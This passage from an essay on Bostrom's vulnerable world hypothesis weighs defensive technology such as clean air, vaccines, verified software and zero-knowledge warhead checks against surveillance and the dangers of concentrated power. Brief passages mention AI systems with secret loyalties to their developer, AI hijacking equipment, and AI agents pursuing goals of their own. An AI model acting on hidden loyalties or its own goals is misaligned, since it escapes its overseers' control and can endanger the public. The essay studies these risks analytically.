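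The physicist Michael Nielsen accepts more of Bostrom's pessimism. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he thinks people will probably discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary small group do catastrophic damage. But he points out that whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on the surroundings. A pathogen that kills most of one population may not harm another that is already immune. If so, a protective invention that arrives early enough can turn what would have been one of Bostrom's black balls into a grey one.

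### Protection that works whoever attacks

Clean indoor air is the simplest example. A filter removes a virus from the air whether it came from a terrorist attack, a laboratory accident or an animal, and nobody has to read anyone's messages for it to work.

If an infected person steadily breathes virus into a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus settles at a level inversely proportional to the rate at which the room gets clean air. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, adding a filter that cleans the equivalent of another five roomfuls an hour cuts the concentration to 2/7 of its earlier level, or about 29 per cent.

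A household fan attached to a box of furnace filters can supply a 200-cubic-metre classroom with five to seven roomfuls of clean air an hour, for roughly US$100 in parts. Dal Porto and colleagues tested this design in *Characterizing the performance of a do-it-yourself (DIY) box fan air filter* (2022). It delivered about 1,020 to 1,440 cubic metres of clean air an hour, roughly ten times as much per dollar as commercial air cleaners. The fan is noisy, however, and the filters need replacing.

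Lamps that emit far-UVC (ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres) may do much better. Eadie and colleagues installed five of them in a room-sized chamber with three air changes an hour (*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, 2022). The steady level of live airborne bacteria fell by 98.4 per cent, as much as another 184 air changes an hour would achieve. The light stayed within the skin exposure limits that an American professional body recommends. However, the experiment did not measure infections among people who work, eat and talk at close range.

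A rough calculation illustrates the possible effect on an epidemic. Suppose each infected person would infect three others without the fans, and 80 per cent of infections come from shared room air and the rest from close contact. If the risk of infection is proportional to the dose, the box fans reduce the number from 3 to 3 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7), or about 1.3. The epidemic still grows, but reducing this number by a further quarter would end it.

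Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends in much this way. Filters and ventilation already make it hard for the virus to spread. Pocket air testers receive a software update for the new virus, and about 60 per cent of people voluntarily wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive.

For a virus as contagious as measles, with perhaps 15 new infections per case, the same fans would leave more than six. Even perfectly clean room air would leave three, because of the close contacts. Drago and Laine therefore recommend several imperfect layers of protection. They suggest monitoring wastewater for any pathogen that is increasing quickly, ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems, and a haze of triethylene glycol, a chemical they describe as safe to breathe and possibly better than ultraviolet light at killing pathogens. They give no performance figures. Four layers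 that each missed 10 per cent of threats would let only 1 threat in 10,000 through if their failures were independent, but they probably would not be, since an attacker who knows about the layers can look for something that evades several.

Vaccines target specific pathogens but can protect people everywhere, including at close range. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine two days later. Britain was the first country to authorize a fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the genome was published. Most of that time went on testing and manufacturing. Drago and Laine call the trials needed for approval a bottleneck. Buterin imagines that instructions for a vaccine could be ready within weeks and that any modern medical facility could follow them.

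Slowing the spread of a disease leaves more time to develop a vaccine. An outbreak of 1,000 cases needs about 23 doublings to reach eight billion people. If cases doubled every week, that would take 161 days, and a vaccine that took 326 days to develop would be too late for nearly everyone. If clean air and masks stretched the doubling time to three weeks, the same spread would take 483 days.

Software can also be protected regardless of who attacks it. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input. A computer can check the proof, so users don't have to trust the programmer. The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which Klein and colleagues presented in *seL4* (2009). It had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 11 person-years, plus nine more for tools that others could reuse.

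At that rate, verifying the more than 30 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 38,000 person-years. Drago and Laine hope that AI will make such proofs affordable and will rewrite old, insecure programs from scratch. They worry most about old code that controls physical infrastructure at organizations with little technical skill. Even a perfect proof covers only the properties in its specification, and it won't stop an employee who misuses a legitimate password.

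### Structured transparency and the secret warhead

Some dangers need inspection because no filter or proof can make them harmless. The inspector usually learns far more than the inspection requires. Structured transparency is meant to prevent this, often using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person could prove that they are over 18 without disclosing their name or date of birth. In Buterin's imagined pandemic, thousands of people share air-quality data using such proofs and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can infer much about any one person.

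A cryptographic proof about data doesn't establish that the data describe the world correctly, which is a serious problem in disarmament. Suppose two countries agree to dismantle 1,000 nuclear warheads each. An inspector must check that the objects delivered are real warheads, not decoys, but the host country won't let a foreigner measure them because the measurements would reveal how to build one.

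*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposes a way to verify warheads without revealing their design. Each object is compared with a reference warhead, which the inspector could pick at random from missiles on active duty. A machine fires neutrons through the object at an array of detectors. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count, and together these counts form the negative of the picture.

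Suppose, with invented numbers, that a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons reach detector A and 500 reach detector B. The host preloads A with 7,000 counts and B with 9,500, so after the measurement both show about 10,000, as does every other detector. The inspector sees a blank image and learns nothing about the warhead's shape.

Suppose the host delivers a fake in which lead replaces the uranium, so that 3,600 neutrons reach detector A, bringing its total to 10,600. Neutron counts vary randomly by about the square root of their average. Here the average is 10,000, so the normal variation is about 100. An inspector would almost certainly notice an excess of 600, about six times that variation.

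The random variation must not reveal anything either. If the host always preloaded exactly 7,000 and 9,500 counts, only the neutrons from the measurement would vary, by about 55 at A and 22 at B, and the inspector could use these differences to reconstruct the picture. The preloaded counts therefore have to vary randomly as well, as though the same beam had produced them, so that the total at every detector varies by about 100.

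A dishonest host could preload detectors to suit the fake, with 6,400 counts at A. To catch this, the inspector has the host prepare two sets of detectors, then decides at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the delivered object. If the host has prepared one set for the genuine warhead and one for the fake, the deception succeeds only if the inspector happens to choose the pairing the host planned for, a chance of one in two. The chance of it succeeding in ten rounds out of ten, with fresh detectors each time, is 1 in 1,024. An honest host can prepare identical sets and pass whichever way the inspector assigns them.

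The proposed detectors contain droplets that form bubbles when neutrons hit them. They need no electronics during the measurement, which matters because each side would suspect the other of tampering with a circuit.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea only in computer simulations, but physical experiments followed. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe and colleagues describe a version they built with bubble detectors, which showed whether two metal objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2018), by Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, reports a test of another method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A beam of high-energy photons passes through the warhead,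 where each isotope absorbs photons at characteristic energies. The remaining photons strike a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts that only the host knows, and detectors measure the radiation the foil emits. Because the foil's make-up is secret, the measurement doesn't reveal the warhead's composition. The method distinguished stand-ins for genuine warheads from hoaxes in realistic measurement times.

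These experiments used stand-ins, not real warheads. The comparison also shows only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a fake, every matching fake will pass, so the inspector needs a convincing way to choose the reference. And comparing delivered objects can't find a warhead that the host has hidden elsewhere.

Even so, the warhead method shows that inspection can be effective without exposing everything. Warheads suit the method unusually well because the inspector knows in advance exactly what to check, the object stays still, and both governments have agreed to the inspection. Checking whether a private laboratory contains anything that could start a pandemic would be much harder, because there is no reference object for the whole category of dangerous things. The closest equivalent in biology is the encrypted screening of DNA orders, for which Nielsen describes a working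 prototype.

Structured transparency can also require several people to consent before anyone sees more. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir introduced in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), does this without a trusted guard. For example, a system can encode the key to stored records as the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, then give each of five trustees a different point on the curve. Any three trustees can combine their points to work out the parabola, and hence the key. With only two points, every possible key remains equally likely, so two trustees together know no more about the key than an outsider does.

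If each of the five trustees had an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three were corrupt would be about 0.9 per cent. But if one president appointed all five, they might all be corrupt together. The mathematics prevents anyone from opening the records alone, but only political institutions can keep the trustees independent.

### Automated inspection and what people would have to trust

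A drug-sniffing dog can detect whether a suitcase contains drugs without revealing anything else inside. The US Supreme Court relied on this in *United States v. Place* (1983), when it held that letting a trained dog sniff luggage in a public place was not a search under the Constitution. A more ambitious version of this kind of inspection would use cameras and other sensors with software that looks for a short list of catastrophic violations, alerts an inspector if it finds one, and immediately deletes everything else.

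Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether such a system could suppress catastrophic risks while protecting liberty at least as well as we do today. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", using "provably" to mean very strong guarantees, some of them mathematical. He thinks a mathematical proof that the whole system is good is impossible. He sees a lot of room for improvement, which he finds encouraging, because existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and rarely give any of the work to people with different motives. He admits that he has not worked out a design.

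People would first have to trust whoever writes the list of violations. A system that detects bomb-making could detect banned books after a small change to the software. On Pettit's account, a government that could make that change at will would dominate the residents. Residents would be much freer if a change required public notice, a vote and a court's consent.

They would also have to trust that the cameras run the published software and keep no secret copies. Auditors can inspect code, and special chips can sign a statement about which program is running, but then everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Deletion is especially hard to prove, because copying data leaves no trace in the original. The safest sensor is probably one that, like the dog, physically cannot record much, but such sensors are useful only for simple questions.

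False alarms would be a problem even if no part of the system were compromised. Each one would expose an innocent person's private life to an inspector. Suppose the software makes one decision per person per minute, or 525,600 a year. To expose an average person only once in an 80-year life, it could raise no more than one false alarm in about 42 million decisions. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the exposure, but the software would then miss more attackers.

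Nielsen also warns that inspectors may not recognize the danger they are looking at. A nineteenth-century general touring the Manhattan Project would have understood from its size and secrecy that it was important, but not why anyone would want to process so much uranium. Software that reports only known violations will likewise miss a newly invented weapon. And if the system has deleted all other data, investigators can't go back and look. Keeping encrypted records that several trustees must unlock would let them do so, but it would recreate an archive that someone could abuse.

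Inspectors may themselves carry out attacks. In 2001, letters containing anthrax sent to American politicians and media offices killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation. Nielsen uses the case to show that defensive programmes provide the expertise and materials that make attacks possible.

One of Huemer's readers suggested monitoring dangerous machines instead of people. Software in every potentially destructive device would detect misuse and raise an alarm or shut the device down, and perhaps not even the government could read its data. In a reply to *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer called this a good suggestion but expected people to disable the software or disconnect the computer from the dangerous part. He seems right about devices that people own and can open at home. The idea is more promising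 for large machines that few companies make and that stop working without regular authorization. According to a comment on the forum post *Mike Huemer on the case for tyranny*, Huemer was also interested in "distributed monitoring" by 2021 but had not thought about it enough to advocate it.

Buterin proposes such an authorization system for an emergency involving AI. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, would run only if they received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If AI began to look catastrophically dangerous, any of the three could withhold its signature, with the aim of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

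This is a surprisingly centralized measure from an advocate of decentralization. But a signature would authorize either every device or none, so the three bodies couldn't switch off a critic's computers and leave everyone else's running. They would have hardly any power over particular people, despite having a great deal over the whole industry. Buterin would turn to this measure only if he became convinced that liability rules were not enough.

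These kinds of protection and inspection are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | In use | Demonstrated | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Ventilation and filters | Far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber | Enough lamps, glycol haze and pocket testers to stop a pandemic |
| Rapid vaccines | Authorization within a year | Design within days | Local production within weeks |
| Provably correct software | Small, critical programs | AI-written proofs for small programs | Replacing most old infrastructure code |
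| Structured transparency | Some digital identity checks | Warhead comparison with stand-ins | Warhead comparison under a treaty |
| Inspection that reports only violations | Narrow detectors, such as sniffer dogs | Encrypted DNA screening, in a prototype | General monitoring that provably keeps nothing else |

### Is attack cheaper than defence?

Huemer's main objection to defensive technology is that it is "generally a losing game", because destroying things is easier and cheaper than protecting them. As an example, he says that when the Soviet Union was considering a missile defence, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara warned that the United States would respond by building more missiles. Building *n* missiles cost less than building a system to destroy *n* missiles, so the Americans could always overwhelm the defence. In Huemer's telling, the Soviets then gave up the idea.

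The actual history is more complicated than Huemer's version. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Conversation* (2011) places the discussion at a lunch in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, where McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. But the Soviet Union did build a limited defence. According to Naked Capitalism's *Golden Dome Dangers* (2025), it installed 100 interceptors around Moscow, and the United States aimed still more warheads at the city to overwhelm them. In a war, Moscow would have suffered even worse destruction than with no defence at all, which supports McNamara's argument better than Huemer's version does.

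The costs still seem to favour the attacker. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* estimates that the United States has spent more than US$200 billion on missile defence over about two decades. In *Defending the United States*, Fetter and Sankaran (2022) found that the agency in charge had not shown that its system against long-range missiles could defeat simple countermeasures. These countermeasures would cost a trivial amount compared with building the missiles.

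However, an attacker who can build more missiles won't necessarily do so. Wohlstetter (1974) rejected the supposed "iron law" that every build-up provokes an equal or greater reaction. He argued that a government's response depends on whether it thinks the effort is worth sacrificing other goals. Some attackers, such as someone who has stolen a single missile, can't respond to a defence by building more. RAND's *'House of Dynamite' and Where U.S. Missile Defense Goes from Here* (2025) points out that even a limited defence could stop a small accidental or unauthorized launch, if it worked.

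The undeterrable attackers in Bostrom's argument are individuals and small groups, not superpowers, so governments could far outspend them. Suppose 8,000 attackers could each spend US$100,000, for a total of US$800 million. If governments spent 0.1 per cent of world output on defence, that would be about US$126 billion a year, nearly 160 times as much. They could afford defence even if it cost 100 times as much as attack. This comparison does not hold if each attack costs only US$100, or if a single failure kills billions.

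The value of a defence also depends on whether the defender has to pay again for every new threat. Suppose general protection costs *F*, stopping each weapon costs an extra *v*, and making each weapon costs the attacker *a*. Stopping *n* weapons then costs *F* + *nv*, while making them costs *na*. If *v* is larger than *a*, as with missile interceptors, an attacker with enough money can exhaust the defender by adding weapons. If *v* is close to zero, adding weapons achieves very little.

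Two simultaneous pandemics illustrate the difference. An attacker with the skills and equipment to make one dangerous virus could probably make a second for less. Defenders would need a second vaccine, with its own trials and production. If the world's factories needed a year to make enough of one vaccine for everybody, they would need about two years to make enough of both. Hospitals would have to treat both sets of patients, and a test for one virus wouldn't detect the other. Huemer's argument is therefore quite strong for vaccines.

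Filters don't have this problem, because the same fans in the earlier example would reduce the infections per case from 3 to 1.3 for both viruses. Masks would also work against both, but people would have to wear them and stay at home more often. An attacker might look for a disease that spreads by another route, but general protection exists for several other routes too. Drago and Laine compare ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems to the filtration and chlorination that ended waterborne epidemics of typhoid and cholera without a separate treatment for each strain.

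Huemer's readers found other weaknesses in his claim. One asked whether a technology that can create extremely virulent viruses should also be able to create extremely effective cures. It might, but a cure has to reach billions of people after the virus has started to spread. Another pointed out that Huemer's own case for anarchism, in one of his books, relies on defence being cheaper than attack. Both claims can be true of particular technologies, but neither should be the default assumption for a technology nobody has invented yet.

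Huemer's other objection, that nobody can anticipate every threat, is stronger. General protection reduces this problem. Clean air, for example, works against viruses that no one has thought of, though it doesn't help against a completely different kind of weapon.

Money may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Someone who installs filters in a restaurant also protects people the customers would have infected later, but those people don't pay for the filters. Nielsen therefore expects markets to provide too little safety. He suggests taxing technologies that harm third parties, though the harm from a future catastrophe would be very hard to price. Buterin would make the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hijacked it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it beforehand. Drago and Laine want governments to fund protective technology on the model of Operation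 Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. 80,000 Hours also mentions a private effort, a start-up programme inspired by Buterin's ideas and run by the British incubator Entrepreneur First.

Protective technology can also concentrate power. Nielsen is "extremely uneasy" that technical solutions transfer power to the people who design and build them. This worry is small for a box fan that anyone can assemble, but much larger for an implant that controls people's immune systems, a speculative defence against pandemics that Nielsen also discusses. Whoever controlled the implant's software could attack the people it was supposed to protect.

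The defensive approach is therefore strongest against airborne disease, many software attacks and small missile attacks, where general protection can work without identifying the attacker or where the attacker lacks the means to overwhelm it. Huemer's objection applies most strongly to a large nuclear arsenal, and to several engineered diseases at once if vaccines are the only protection. Nielsen also accepts that there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin that no defence can stop. His extreme example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he considers implausible, but he takes self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings more seriously. The only protection against such recipes may be to stop people from developing them.

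Bostrom's "easy nukes" would be almost as bad. Nobody could afford to make every city blast-proof, so people would still need to find the bomb-makers before they attacked. Structured transparency could make that search less dangerous to everyone else.

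## The case that concentrated power is the greater danger

Structured transparency limits what the people running a monitoring system can learn, but a government with enough power could remove the limits. Some writers think an authority strong enough to eliminate the worst technological risks would be a greater risk. They argue that governments have a terrible record, that a single authority has no backup, that automation may let rulers govern without anyone's cooperation, and that a regime that watches everybody might never fall.

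### Who has done the killing so far

The deadliest attack by private individuals, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000 people. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million, including 30 million who starved in the Great Leap Forward.

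Some historians give much lower figures. Timothy Snyder (2011), in *Hitler vs. Stalin*, attributes about 12 million noncombatant deaths to Nazi Germany and 9 million to the Soviet Union under Stalin, including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. Estimates of deaths in the Chinese famine range from about 15 million to 45 million. Even the lowest of these figures add up to about 36 million, or about 12,000 times the death toll of the 11 September attacks.

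None of these regimes ruled the world. On Caplan's figure, Maoist China killed about 10 per cent of the roughly 650 million people it governed in the late 1950s. According to 80,000 Hours, the Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A world government that killed at Mao's rate would kill 800 million of today's eight billion people, short of Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion, while one that killed at the Khmer Rouge's rate would kill two billion.

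This history is weaker evidence about the future than it looks. Only states had the means to kill millions, so we can't infer from the figures what individuals would do with the same means. Also, most of the Nazis' victims lived in countries Germany had occupied, and a world authority might prevent wars of conquest.

Still, security alone doesn't make governments gentle. Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and that the main purpose of the brutality was to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. He notes that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. This counts against the argument that rulers who could never lose power would have no rational reason to torture dissidents. Rose Hadshar considers that argument in her article for 80,000 Hours but doesn't find it compelling. An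 authority that only wanted to prevent plagues would not need to remake human nature, but its successors might have other ambitions.

### A single point of failure

Suppose the world consists of ten independent blocs, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny this century. The chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10), but the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If a single world government had the same 10 per cent chance, there would be a 10 per cent chance that everyone would live under tyranny. Real blocs influence one another, so one in ten billion is far too low, but in a world with several blocs, people under a tyranny would probably still have somewhere to flee to.

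For a contagious weapon the result is the opposite. If each bloc has a 10 per cent chance of letting somebody release a virus that kills people everywhere, the chance of disaster is 65 per cent. Under a single government with the same failure rate, it would be 10 per cent. Dividing power lowers the risk of a disaster that requires every bloc to fail, but raises the risk of one that any single bloc can cause. Much of the disagreement about world government comes from this difference.

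A single government may also fail more often. Caplan points out that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and that Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Concentrated power let each man's peculiarities decide the fate of millions, and their subordinates were afraid to report bad news. But Caplan also notes that Stalin developed nuclear weapons very fast by making them the economy's first priority. Such a regime would probably be good at fighting a danger it took seriously but bad at noticing a new one, which is a serious weakness if the next dangerous technology is unfamiliar.

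An authority that could prevent a catastrophe might not want to. In a discussion of his essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok claims that worldwide surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient against a cheap weapon. He argues that vaccines, protective equipment or drugs might work instead, and that a government that sees everything can stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics. It might even create one to keep its position. Tabarrok uses farm subsidies as an example of power without the right incentives. Economists have long known that these are wasteful, but almost every country has them because they benefit a small, politically active group.

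One reader replied that Tabarrok exaggerated Bostrom's recommendation. Bostrom claims only a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance and policing, which other reasons may outweigh. The reader added that a weapon counts as a black ball only if it devastates civilization by default, so assuming a black ball already means assuming that masks and vaccines won't be enough. That is a good answer to the "not necessary" objection, though it leaves open whether any real weapon fits the description.

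The "not sufficient" half of the claim is stronger, because nothing about the weapon guarantees that the authority will behave well. But farm subsidies are an imperfect comparison, because a plague could kill the rulers too, unless they kept a vaccine for themselves.

*Liberalism Forever* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, August 2026) uses a theory from political science to explain when rulers protect the public. A leader must please enough supporters to stay in power. With US$1 billion to spend, a dictator who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them US$1 million. A democratic leader who needs ten million voters can give each only US$100, and would do better to spend the money on something that benefits everyone, such as cleaner air, if voters value it at more than US$100 each. The theory implies that concentrating power weakens a ruler's incentive to protect the public, even though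 that protection was supposed to justify concentrating power.

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a legal scholar, defend markets and democracy as the best institutions even for a distant future with advanced AI and space colonies. They argue that markets draw out knowledge that people can't put into words by making them choose between real products at real prices. A central planner with better computers could process more information but would still need a way to collect it.

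Goldstein and Salib's argument about error correction bears more directly on catastrophic risk. They argue that voters can correct mistakes without knowing which policy is best, because they only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, without bloodshed. They think this ability becomes more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict and bad policies become easier to entrench.

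Those who argue for preserving error correction seem right about policies whose failures people can survive. A government that bans the wrong research or appoints a brutal police chief can lose the next election. But if one mistake lets somebody release a virus that kills billions, the next election comes too late to correct it. Error correction can still help before such a disaster, when a small outbreak or a failed attack reveals the weakness.

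### Rulers who can do without people

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can all refuse to cooperate. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Hadshar fears that advanced AI will remove this check. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI systems did the work, the people directing them would no longer have to convince a large workforce that the project was acceptable.

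Coups can succeed with very few people even now. Hadshar mentions that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Small groups like these depend on other forces not intervening. Plotters with automated weapons might be able to fight anyone who did intervene. Hadshar describes three ways plotters could get control of such weapons: an official could train the weapons to obey him instead of the law, a developer could give them a secret loyalty, or an intruder could hack many at once.

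The High-tech Panopticon might need millions of officers to review its false alarms. Employing them would be ruinously expensive, but each of them could refuse an order or leak a document. Better software would make the system affordable by replacing these officers, which would also remove a check on its abuse.

Hadshar also worries, like Drago and Laine, that governments would lose much of their selfish reason to look after people. In her version, this would happen because AI companies would provide nearly all government revenue. Elections might continue, but she suggests they could be too slow to have much influence when technology was changing very fast.

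Goldstein and Salib think people with such fears neglect institutions. Pessimists often compare a fully automated country to an oil state, whose rulers can ignore the public because they don't need its taxes. Goldstein and Salib reply that the comparison applies to states that own the resource and live on income from abroad. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would still need their taxes, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. Even if one private company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government that would tax or expropriate it.

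This reply gives a good reason to think that a working democracy would share the wealth, but it doesn't explain what would keep the democracy working once nobody had to obey it. A government with obedient automated police could seize the machines from their owners, and a company with automated forces could refuse to pay taxes.

Hadshar accepts that concentrated power could reduce some other dangers. One country without rivals would not fight a great-power war, and a sole AI developer would have less reason to cut corners on safety. Bioweapons would be much less of a threat if only one actor could make them. But she argues that regulation, international agreements and technical work could also manage these risks, and that a struggle to become the sole power might make everyone more reckless before anyone won. She also thinks power may stay distributed by default, since most people who are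 powerful today would lose from extreme concentration.

### Why a world regime might never fall

Caplan thinks the worst regimes of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer than they did. Only a crushing military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and later leaders softened their systems. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatized farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms led to the collapse of the Soviet Union. All three had risen through their own country's Communist Party. In Caplan's view, leaders lost faith in their systems largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

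A regime can protect its future leaders from such doubts by isolating the country, as North Korea has done. But an isolated country learns little from abroad and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow the regime. In a post on Econlib (2005), Caplan calls this "the totalitarian dilemma". A totalitarian world government would escape it, because officials would have no free country to admire and the regime could stagnate without a rival overtaking it.

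Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make such a regime last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet authorities kept the population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, but the real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about brain scans that could expose such sceptics, genetic engineering that could make people docile, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

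He may underrate the kind of surveillance that Bostrom describes. Someone has to watch Orwell's telescreen, but software could review everything a rising official had said to family and friends over 30 years. Gorbachev became leader at 54, and under such a system a future reformer like him would have to hide any doubts for an entire career.

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if it falls to one. These estimates imply at most a 20 per cent chance that the world unites under one government, because 25 per cent of 20 per cent is already 5 per cent. He admits that the estimates involve guesswork. His main claim is that lasting tyranny is 250 times as likely under a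 single world government as it is if the number of countries doesn't fall.

In 2008 he wrote on Econlib that he had "never lost a night's sleep" over the scenario, and that anyone who feared for their own future after reading his chapter was taking him too seriously.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than today's arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, but he worries that it might later become totalitarian, with no free country outside it to provide a safety valve. He thinks a world government could grow gradually out of agreements on trade or the environment, much as the European Economic Community became the European Union.

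Goldstein and Salib are less worried about lock-in. They examine *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which explains how AI could preserve a set of values indefinitely. The argument assumes a dominant institution whose military and economic power nobody can contest. No such institution has ever existed, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why people in a pluralistic society would agree to create one. Separate branches of government, individual rights and regular elections all exist partly to prevent such an institution from forming.

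But fear of catastrophe could be such a reason. A global authority that kept a nuclear arsenal in case anyone rearmed, and could force every unwilling state to monitor its citizens, would be close to the dominant institution that lock-in requires. Their reassurance therefore applies to today's world, but much less to the one that the strongest version of Bostrom's remedy would create.

### Would dangerous citizens make rulers share?

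Felix's critic welcomed cheap weapons because they would help ordinary people against their rulers. Goldstein and Salib make a more careful argument of this kind, using a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which elites give people the vote because they fear revolution.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country produces 100 a year, of which the elite takes 70 and ordinary people get 30. A revolt would destroy 30 and have a 60 per cent chance of success, and the winners would take everything that was left. Ordinary people could then expect 0.6 × 70 = 42 a year from revolting, and the elite could expect 28. The elite would do much better to hand over another 12 a year, which would leave it with 58 and remove the reason to revolt.

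But people wouldn't believe the promise. If the danger of revolt exists in only one year out of four, the elite can stop paying in the other three, and the average payment falls to 3. Ordinary people would then get only 33, so they revolt while they can. Extending the vote solves the problem because the majority then sets taxes every year, including the years when there is no danger of revolt.

Goldstein and Salib add that if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, cheap weapons may give leaders more to fear from citizens, and a credible promise to share may matter even more than it does now. They accept that technology could also help the state detect a revolt. But they point out that if AI agents had goals of their own, rulers who relied on them to suppress people might have to bargain with them.

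The model works for people who want something that rulers can give them and who stop threatening once they get it. No concession would satisfy an undeterrable attacker who wants to destroy civilization. Better wages and free elections might make such attackers rarer, but under Bostrom's assumptions even halving their number would reduce the risk by less than 10 per cent.

A revolution also needs thousands of people who think their grievance is worth dying for, so the threat of one is roughly proportional to how many people the government has wronged. A home-made plague would give one angry person as much leverage as a mass movement has. If eight billion people could each threaten a catastrophe, rulers could not satisfy all of them, because some would make opposite demands.

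Frightened rulers could also disarm everyone instead of sharing. World output is about US$15,800 per person a year, so sharing 12 per cent of it, as in the example, would cost nearly US$1,900. Bostrom supposes that monitoring would cost US$140. A selfish ruler would choose the monitoring, unless citizens could stop it before it was complete. If surveillance is cheap, destructive power in private hands may therefore push governments away from democracy rather than towards it.

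### Whether monitoring powers stay within their remit

People who fear concentrated power often predict that a system built to find mass murderers will end up watching critics. There is a lot of evidence on this, most of it from democracies, where surveillance powers face more resistance than they would under a world regime.

In 1975 and 1976 a US Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the country's intelligence agencies. Its report *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes a general "tendency of intelligence activities to expand beyond their initial scope". The CIA opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973 and built an index of almost 1.5 million names from them. The FBI spent more than 25 years investigating whether the NAACP had communist connections, although a report in the first year had found that the NAACP tended to avoid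 such connections. The FBI also sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as a suggestion to kill himself. The committee found that administrations of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's, had used intelligence for political purposes.

Secrecy and vague rules made much of this possible, so a system with courts and written limits should do better. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, is a useful test. It allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their communications with Americans. The FBI may search the collected data for information about Americans only under certain conditions, and a special court reviews the programme.

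In April 2022 that court described the FBI's violations of the search rules as "persistent and widespread". The government had reported more than 278,000 improper searches. FBI staff had looked up people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and one analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department later concluded that only eight of the search terms used for the donors were connected closely enough to foreign influence to meet the standard.

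But the checks had an effect. The FBI changed its software so that staff had to opt in to searching this data, and required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. Its reported searches for Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to 57,000 in 2023, and the court found in 2023 that compliance had improved. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that such searches generally require a warrant. The system had gone well beyond its rules, but outsiders could find this out and partly correct it.

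Emergency powers also tend to outlast their purpose. A Senate committee reported in 1973 that the United States had been in a state of declared emergency for 40 years, and that 470 provisions of law gave the president extra powers as a result. Congress responded in 1976 with a law that let both houses end an emergency by simple majority. The Supreme Court ruled this kind of legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency if the president objects. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it.

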